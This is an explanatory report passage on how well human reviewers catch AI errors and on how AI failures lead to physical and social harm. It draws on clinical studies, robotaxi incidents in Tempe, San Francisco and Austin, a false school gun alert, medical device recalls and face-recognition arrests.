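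Experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough for the radiologists to trust the product, and a good product would produce much longer runs. But a good product would also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and a radiologist who saw a product make that many errors in practice might soon stop relying on its suggestions.

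Wrong advice is especially persuasive when it seems to come with evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

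The averages don't show that physicians more often gave up a right answer when a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the model, so they may have rated sources more favorably when they already found the answer convincing. Even so, a hospital that adds citations to help its doctors check the software should not assume that the citations make wrong answers easier to spot.

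Other experiments seem to find much smaller effects, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent, they gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its wrong advice reduced accuracy about one time in ten. This second rate is the one to use for the probability that a person fails to catch an error.

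Asking staff how much they trust an AI system won't reveal whether they can catch its mistakes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, yet they accepted half of the incorrect ones. People can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, others dismissed alerts, and some clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the software make a mistake.

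Over-reliance is harder to recognise in a working hospital, because nobody plants the errors. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. A manager can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

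Warnings can restore some of the caution. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them on 72 physicians with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. The group that saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings. The traffic light is probably least useful for errors that all current models share.

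### When people and AI do better together

A person who overlooks many errors can still be useful if she catches the ones that matter, or if she and the software fail on different cases. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared radiologists with AI services at detecting bleeding in the brain. The radiologists missed 12 haemorrhages and the AI missed 45, but they never missed the same one. In principle, they could find nearly all of the haemorrhages together.

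This is a projection, because it assumes that radiologists would accept the AI's correct alerts and reject the wrong ones. The AI raised a false alarm on 12.65 percent of scans without a haemorrhage, compared with 0.17 percent for the radiologists. After enough false alarms, a radiologist might well dismiss a correct alert that would have saved a patient.

The errors are most likely to stay independent if each side answers before seeing the other's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by Nikolas Zöller that combined physicians' and language models' diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. A computer combined the diagnoses, so no physician could defer to a confident but mistaken model.

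The results are less encouraging when a person reviews the AI's answer and then decides. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better.

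Medicine offers several examples of the second pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI, and found no setting, out of six, in which the assisted clinicians beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. A trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not do clearly better than AI alone.

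In some studies, though, people and AI did better together than either did alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people, a language model, and teams of the two decided how much stock to order, all with help from a standard ordering algorithm. In the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's suggestion. Teams scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10 percent that is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* also cites a programming benchmark in which an agent alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone 18.89 percent, and the two together 31.11 percent.

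AI may be good enough for a patient if it improves on current practice. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes a randomised trial of breast cancer screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary screening, and had 44 percent less reading to do.

Most of these comparisons count all errors equally, a weakness they share with other averages. An AI could be right more often than the doctor who supervises it and still, once in a thousand cases, recommend something so absurd that any doctor would stop it. An experiment with a few hundred cases would probably miss that error, and the doctor's supervision would seem only to make results worse.

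### When the reviewer is the patient

Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms is the only person checking its answers, and usually has no medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested how well people manage in this position. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

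| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People who used the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in two places. First, users often didn't tell the models enough, so in conversation the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out some of the necessary information in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

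The second loss occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. In terms of the five steps, most users had no way to notice which suggestions were wrong.

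One pair of conversations shows a robustness failure in the strict sense. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor comparing the answers would notice the contradiction at once, but each user saw only one of them.

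The study used models from 2024, and its participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, and a person in real pain may describe it more fully. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with it. They also warn against using simulations to settle the question. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than real people did.

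### A snack packet in Baltimore County

People can also recognise a failure quickly and still not prevent the harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of Doritos for a firearm. The detector, made by Omnilert, searches images from more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools.

At least two groups of people reviewed the picture. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at what its spokesman described to The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, as "what appeared to be a firearm". The school system's safety staff then disagreed. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

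- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: The school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It is after school hours, so the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first police officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

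The principal received the alert only for her information. School administrators were also supposed to receive the cancellation, but she did not know the alert had been cancelled when she reported it. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes how officers arrived with guns drawn and ordered several people to the ground. They handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting for a ride home after football practice. Afterwards, several officers examined the picture and concluded that the object looked more like a bag. Allen told the station that he now sometimes waits inside after practice until his ride comes.

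The safety staff had the time and authority to correct the error, and within two minutes they had noticed it, understood it and cancelled the alert. But cancelling an alert in the software doesn't stop someone else from phoning in a report, and the people who knew there was no gun had no part in the call that brought the police. The principal made her report eleven minutes after the cancellation, so there was plenty of time to tell her.

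The school system responded with annual reminders to staff about what the alerts mean, and told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior safety or school officials. Sending the alert to principals only after safety staff have confirmed it would be more reliable, because it would not depend on everyone remembering the training. However, it would delay the alert to principals by a minute or two if the gun were real.

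### A school bus in Austin

In the next case, the system was in a safe state until a person intervened. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. About a month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall because its cars passed stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

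A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

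The remote worker had authority and, since the car was standing still, plenty of time, but failed to understand the situation. The NTSB has not yet established why, though the poor design of the exchange may have contributed. A wrong "yes" would have made an empty car wait briefly, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child, yet either answer needed only one person. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm every "no". But a second worker, like a second detector, would help little if the same unclear camera image misled both. When the image is unclear, the car should wait until the stop arms fold in.

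Remote workers can help only when the car can stop and wait for them. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but struck a student on foot, who suffered minor injuries. The remote worker, who was in Michigan, could not have prevented the collision and, according to the NTSB, called emergency services after it happened.

### Does oversight protect people or move the blame?

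Many companies and regulators treat human oversight as a safeguard, and substantial evidence supports this. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected almost five times as many answers as they spoiled. Human editing removed most of the errors from dictated notes. The safety staff in Baltimore County recognised the false alarm within two minutes, and without them the school system would not have reviewed it at all. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices built on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would treat a function under a clinician's continuous supervision differently from one that acts alone.

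Critics reply that oversight often does little except determine whom to blame. After the incident in Baltimore County, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program was "based on human verification" and had done what it was supposed to do. The school system then announced next steps that concerned its staff and the police rather than the detector. After the incident in Austin, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not yet determined the cause. The remote worker did make an error, but Waymo decided what to ask, what the worker could see and how much depended on the answer.

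Doctors fear the same treatment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The groups would benefit from this change, but their argument is a good one for failures of the model, since a doctor who sees one answer at a time can't discover that an irrelevant remark would change it. The argument is weaker for failures caused by workload, since the hospital decides how many notes a doctor has to review in an hour.

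The critics have strong evidence that reviewers miss errors, but their evidence that oversight mainly shifts blame consists of incidents and headlines. The two positions are also compatible, since a reviewer may catch half of the errors and take the blame for the rest, and patients are still better off with her. The main danger is that a developer or regulator counts on her to catch 90 percent and so accepts a less robust model. If the model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 notes, a reviewer who catches 90 percent lets through one per 10,000 notes. If she catches 38 percent, as in the table above, she lets through more than six times as many.

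### Where recovery is realistic

To catch a failure, a reviewer needs information other than the system's own output. The pharmacist knew that the patient did not have cancer. A nurse who reads "75 mg of aspirin" in a note has nothing to compare it with unless she looks up the patient's diagnosis, and a surgeon who steers by a navigation device may have no other view of the instrument's tip. Where the original recording or picture exists, a system that shows it next to the output gives the reviewer a chance to spot a mismatch. Expertise also gives a reviewer something to compare the output with. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a professional may be better placed than a patient to recognise a questionable answer. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA paper raises the question of whether ending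 advice to a patient with "talk to your doctor" makes it any less of an instruction.

Whether people can catch a failure in time depends less on how fast they react than on whether the system can wait. A payment can wait until tomorrow, and a robotaxi behind a school bus can wait for a minute, but a car at 70 km/h can't wait at all. Where waiting is possible, the safest arrangement is for the system to do nothing until somebody approves it, so that a distracted reviewer causes a delay instead of an injury. Kenwood High School had the opposite arrangement, in which an alert could still set off a police response after the experts had rejected it.

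The reviewer also needs to be free to raise false alarms. If a nurse has to justify herself to an angry doctor when she holds up an order, she will hold up fewer orders, including fewer of the dangerous ones. Managers can see the delays that her false alarms cause, but not the injuries that she prevents. They can see what she catches by planting a few plausible errors in her ordinary work at random times, and removing any that she misses before they reach a patient.

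## How failures cause physical harm

A failure that nobody catches in time can injure or kill someone. The five steps of the insulin example (disturbance, failure, hazard, missed recovery and harm) also fit accidents with cars and medical devices, but the evidence for each step varies widely. Investigators may be able to read what a car's software computed in the seconds before a fatal crash, but when an operation goes wrong, the public may have only the allegations in a lawsuit and a denial of them.

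### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data, so all five steps are documented.

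The disturbance was a pedestrian crossing away from any crosswalk. Pedestrians were not rare along that stretch. The city later counted 66 in one day, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. But Uber's design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. But it kept changing its label for her and failed to ever classify her as a pedestrian.

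| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
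| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. Working out a direction takes at least two positions, so after most changes the system treated the object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, as most do. The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's path as a series of new objects, and until the last 1.5 seconds it did not predict that any of them would get in the way.

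She must have looked much the same from one moment to the next, so the system's unstable label for her resembles a lack of local robustness as formally defined. The system would have passed a test that only checked whether it detected her. It reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and a fresh copy of the software would have had the same weakness.

The hazard was a car heading for a person with no plan to slow down for her. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently when there was no need. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision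 entirely. It was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Rough estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that the wrong prediction made the collision hard to avoid, and that Uber's braking rules then removed most of the chance to slow the car before impact. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly it could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, the car would have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph even without the one-second delay before braking. Braking at the 0.92 g that the police calculated for that car and road would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph. If the system had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before the impact, it could have stopped the car within Uber's own limits, in about 42 of the 48 metres available.

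The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably still have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor management of safety. Uber had stopped sending a second operator and rarely checked how well the remaining one paid attention, although people are known to rely too heavily on systems that usually work.

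The other safeguard was the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber's system switched this braking off whenever it was in control, because the two companies feared that their radars would interfere with each other and because the brakes could not choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the true figures might be worse. Even so, Volvo's simpler system might well have saved her.

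After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system switched on, had its own software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Of these changes, only keeping the earlier positions makes the perception and prediction software more robust; the other two reduce the harm when that software fails.

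### The manoeuvre that dragged a woman

The car in Tempe did too little. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car stopped after a collision and then made the harm worse by moving again.

A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi had tracked her correctly until that first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it struck her, at 18.6 mph according to Smart Cities Dive.

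The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again with the woman stuck underneath, according to Luu's notes on the investigation. A driverless car that has hit something can stay where it is or pull over. After a scrape with another car, pulling over makes sense because it clears the lane and gets the passengers away from traffic. After hitting a pedestrian, the car has to stay put until somebody checks where the person is.

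According to Fox Business, the car continued driving because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

In terms of the five steps, the disturbance was a woman thrown in front of the car by another collision, and the failure was the car's mistaken picture of what had just happened. The hazard was that she was underneath a car that was free to move. The most obvious recovery was missing because no driver was on board to get out and look. She survived with serious injuries. Two cars had already struck her, so nobody can say exactly how much of the harm came from the dragging, but it can only have made her injuries worse.

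The evidence is good, though less independent than in Tempe. Cruise hired both Exponent and Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led the investigation, and Smith (2024) notes that GM was also a client of the firm. Koopman's (2024) analysis of the accident relies mainly on the same investigation and notes that Exponent's part contains redactions. The findings are easier to believe because they reflect badly on Cruise. Outsiders might also have learned of the dragging later than they should have. Cruise states that the California DMV suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the DMV, the company did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

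The car's choice between staying put and pulling over depended on the perception that had just failed. A safer rule would have the car stay put after any impact whose cause it can't identify, even if it blocks a lane. That rule would have been better for this woman, but it also has drawbacks when many cars follow it.

### When stopping is safe

A *safe state* is a condition a system can enter after a failure without causing harm. For a car, this usually means standing still. The Cruise car had reached its safe state but then started moving again. Standing still isn't safe on a railway crossing, however, and it may not be safe when hundreds of other cars have stopped too.

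On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of an intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them. Stopping is cautious for a single car that can't tell whether it is safe to cross, but together the cars blocked streets in a city already dealing with a blackout.

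*Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars are supposed to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, where vehicles stop and then take turns. The company said the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a fuller account in its summary of a hearing city legislators held on 2 March 2026. Waymo cited a surge in requests for remote assistance, which delayed its responses to its cars and to emergency crews who called its hotline. One response took almost an hour. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

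SFCTA says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, while Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000. SFCTA's count may include some cars more than once, or the fleet may have been larger than Axios reported. Either way, far too many cars stalled for remote staff to handle them one at a time.

Such help can run out quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, 1,000 cars that each request help once an hour send about 17 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. Then a blackout affects 300 of the cars, and each reaches a dark traffic light after every 2 minutes of driving and requests permission to cross. Without delays, these cars would send 150 requests a minute, but the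 workers can still answer only 40. Each car therefore gets an answer once every 300/40, or 7.5, minutes. It drives for 2 of those minutes and stands still for 5.5, so about 220 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

Adding a few remote workers would barely help. But if the cars sent requests at only one disabled light in five, they would send at most 30 a minute, and the queue would disappear. Waymo also seems to be trying to reduce requests. *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* (O'Kane, 2025) describes a software update that lets the cars cross at disabled lights "more decisively". But a car that crosses without sending a request loses whatever protection the remote worker's answer provided.

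The power cut may also have weakened the safeguard directly. Axios reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and a remote worker can't help a car without a connection. Testing cars at one dead traffic light, with the phone network working and remote staff idle, wouldn't reveal either problem.

The record therefore establishes the disturbance, the failure, the blocked streets and the slow recovery, but not whether the blockage harmed anyone, because SFCTA reports delays rather than injuries. A forty-minute delay can be fatal for a patient whose heart has stopped but may make little difference to one with a sprained ankle.

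#### Systems that can't stop

An aircraft in flight can't pull over and stop as a car can. If its flight-control computer fails over an ocean, switching everything off would be fatal, and the nearest runway may be hours away. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can enter a safe state after a failure, and *fail-operational* if it must keep working.

The time it takes to reach a safe state determines how reliable the backup has to be. Suppose a main computer has just failed, and its backup fails at random, on average once every 100,000 hours. A car that needs 10 seconds to stop at the roadside has about a 1 in 36 million chance of losing its backup before it stops. An aircraft with an identical backup, 3 hours from a runway, has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of losing it before landing, more than a thousand times as high. This is why aircraft need several backups, preferably of different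 designs.

A safe state is also useless if the system doesn't detect that it needs one. If a navigation screen goes blank during surgery, the surgeon can stop and withdraw the instrument, but if it shows the wrong position, she has no reason to stop.

### A disputed case in surgery

Lawsuits over the TruDi Navigation System allege roughly this kind of failure. TruDi helps surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi's software would use machine learning. Acclarent says in court filings that it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it.

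According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the device's roughly three years on the market without AI. It has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since AI was added. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

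The reports are unconfirmed and do not show that the AI, or even the device, caused the injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies any link. It told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during the operations.

Both stroke patients have sued. The public record establishes little of the sequence of events in the case of the first, who had her operation in Texas in June 2022.

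| Step | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Disturbance | No condition that would explain an error |
| Failure | The lawsuit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon; Acclarent denies the allegations |
| Hazard | The patient's lawyer says the surgeon did not know he was near the carotid artery; a court order keeps his records from the public |
| Missed recovery | No public account of what else the surgeon could have checked |
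| Harm | A stroke and five days in intensive care; its cause is in dispute |

Even if TruDi did display a wrong position, the AI may not have been at fault. Acclarent said the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Locating the instrument is a different task, which a navigation system has to perform with or without AI. The two strokes together are also weaker evidence than they may appear, because the same surgeon performed both operations, and anything particular to his patients, equipment or technique could have contributed to both strokes.

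The second patient alleges in the lawsuit that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. If this is true, the danger depends on the kinds of errors in the other 20 percent, because a suggested path that is slightly too long wastes time, while one that runs through an artery could kill the patient. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either lawsuit, and both cases were still open when it published its report.

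### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalled devices without any reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those with validation.

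Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance. That is about twice the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route, which usually doesn't require tests on patients. Almost 97 percent of the AI devices went through their first year after clearance without a recall.

The 43 percent probably also overstates how early the problems appear. Lee and colleagues searched for recalls in November 2024, and many of the devices were new. A device the FDA cleared in early 2024 could have an early recall by then, but not a late one. The researchers also counted each pairing of recall number and device as a separate recall, so one problem that affected five devices could count five times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

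Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an earlier cut-off date in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found recalls for 43 of 903 devices. The most commonly reported problems were with how people used the recalled devices (12 devices) and with software (11). The recall rate was 12.1 percent for products that combine software with hardware and 2.1 percent for software alone. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, since a device with an AI component can also fail because of another part, such as a cable.

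Recalls are not a reliable measure of injuries either, because they depend partly on how careful the company is. A company may recall a product before it hurts anyone, as Waymo did after its cars entered closed construction zones, or it may leave a dangerous product on the market.

### Why incident counts don't give a rate

To find out whether AI made TruDi more dangerous, one would need to know how often operations with it went wrong before and after the change. The number of reports depends on two other things as well:

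reports = uses × incidents per use × reports per incident.

By Reuters' figures, reports rose from fewer than 3 a year before the change to about 25 a year after it, a roughly ninefold increase. If surgeons came to use TruDi three times as often, and each incident led to three times as many reports, the count would rise by the same amount with no change in the risk to a patient. If surgeons instead used it half as often and reported incidents as before, the risk per operation would have risen about eighteenfold. The number of operations is not public, so the reports fit either explanation.

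The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against calculating rates in this way because reports alone can't establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device was responsible, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

The number of reports per incident can also change. A lawsuit or news story may prompt people to report events they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about the same event. Summary reporting can lower the number. Ren and colleagues note that the makers of 552 of the 903 devices they studied could combine certain malfunctions into summaries instead of reporting each one. FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists separate records from a summary reporting programme that ended in April 2019.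 A count that omits those records could jump after the programme ended, even if companies had only changed where they reported.

A reported AI failure may have another cause. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-equipped heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the other reports to data display problems or user confusion. Medtronic has an interest in a low number, but simply counting the reports could overstate the failures by a factor of 16.

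A lack of reports does not show that a device is safe, either. Ren and colleagues found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in the FDA's database of reports or in the European safety notices they searched.

A useful comparison would need the number of operations performed with each version of the software, the same reporting rules before and after the change, and an investigation of each injury. The navigation system could aid those investigations by storing the position it displayed, much as Uber's car stored the labels it assigned to the woman in Tempe. Without such a record, surgeons and engineers may never know whether an injury was caused by a wrong display or a slip of the surgeon's hand.

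Even a complete count of incidents can draw attention to the wrong danger. Before the death in Tempe, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. An engineer studying that list would have worried about cars that brake without good reason, and might have made the software slower to brake.

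## How failures cause social and psychological harm

Social harm usually takes longer to unfold than an injury in a crash. In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. Someone ran a picture of the thief through face recognition software, which compares a face with a database of photographs, and it returned a photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who had never been to Maryland. In June 2021, she was helping her daughter deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma when guards checked her identity and found Maryland warrants for her arrest. She spent six months in jail and lost her job, according to Yu and Wessler in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has taken up her case.

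Williams's arrest required detectives who believed the software's result and a court that issued a warrant. The harm came well over a year after the crime, and it fell on someone who had never used the software. People also dispute social and psychological harms far more than they dispute a crash. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt a safety engineering method that defines a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values. They point out that engineers developed it for technologies such as aircraft, where everyone agrees what counts as unsafe, and that no such agreement exists for AI. A month of dependence on a chatbot, for example, is harder to classify than six months in jail, which anyone would call a harm.

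### Ten innocent people in every search

Suppose the police search 10 million photographs for the face of an unknown thief, and the software wrongly matches two different people in one comparison out of a million. The expected number of innocent candidates is

N × f = 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,

where N is the number of photographs and f is the false-match rate per comparison. The same software on a phone makes a single comparison when a stranger tries to unlock it, so it almost never errs. This is one reason why the EU's rules treat the two uses so differently.

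If the thief's photograph is in the database and the software finds it, the police have eleven candidates, one of them guilty. If it isn't there, all the candidates are innocent, a point that *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) takes from two earlier reports. In general,

share of candidates who are guilty = qh / (qh + Nf),

where q is the probability that the thief is in the database and h is the probability that the software finds a thief who is. With q = 0.5 and h = 0.99, the share is 0.495 / 10.495, or 4.7 percent. An excellent false-match rate therefore leaves each candidate with less than a 1 in 20 chance of being the right person, before the police look at any other evidence.

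The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common real matches are among everything the system examines. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports a trial in Western Australia in which police cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces for wanted people. The cameras raised 209 alerts, and 8 were wrong. Those false alerts amounted to 0.0009 percent of the faces but 3.8 percent of the alerts. If wanted people had been ten times rarer, the same software would have raised about 20 correct alerts and still 8 wrong ones, so 29 percent of its alerts would have been wrong.

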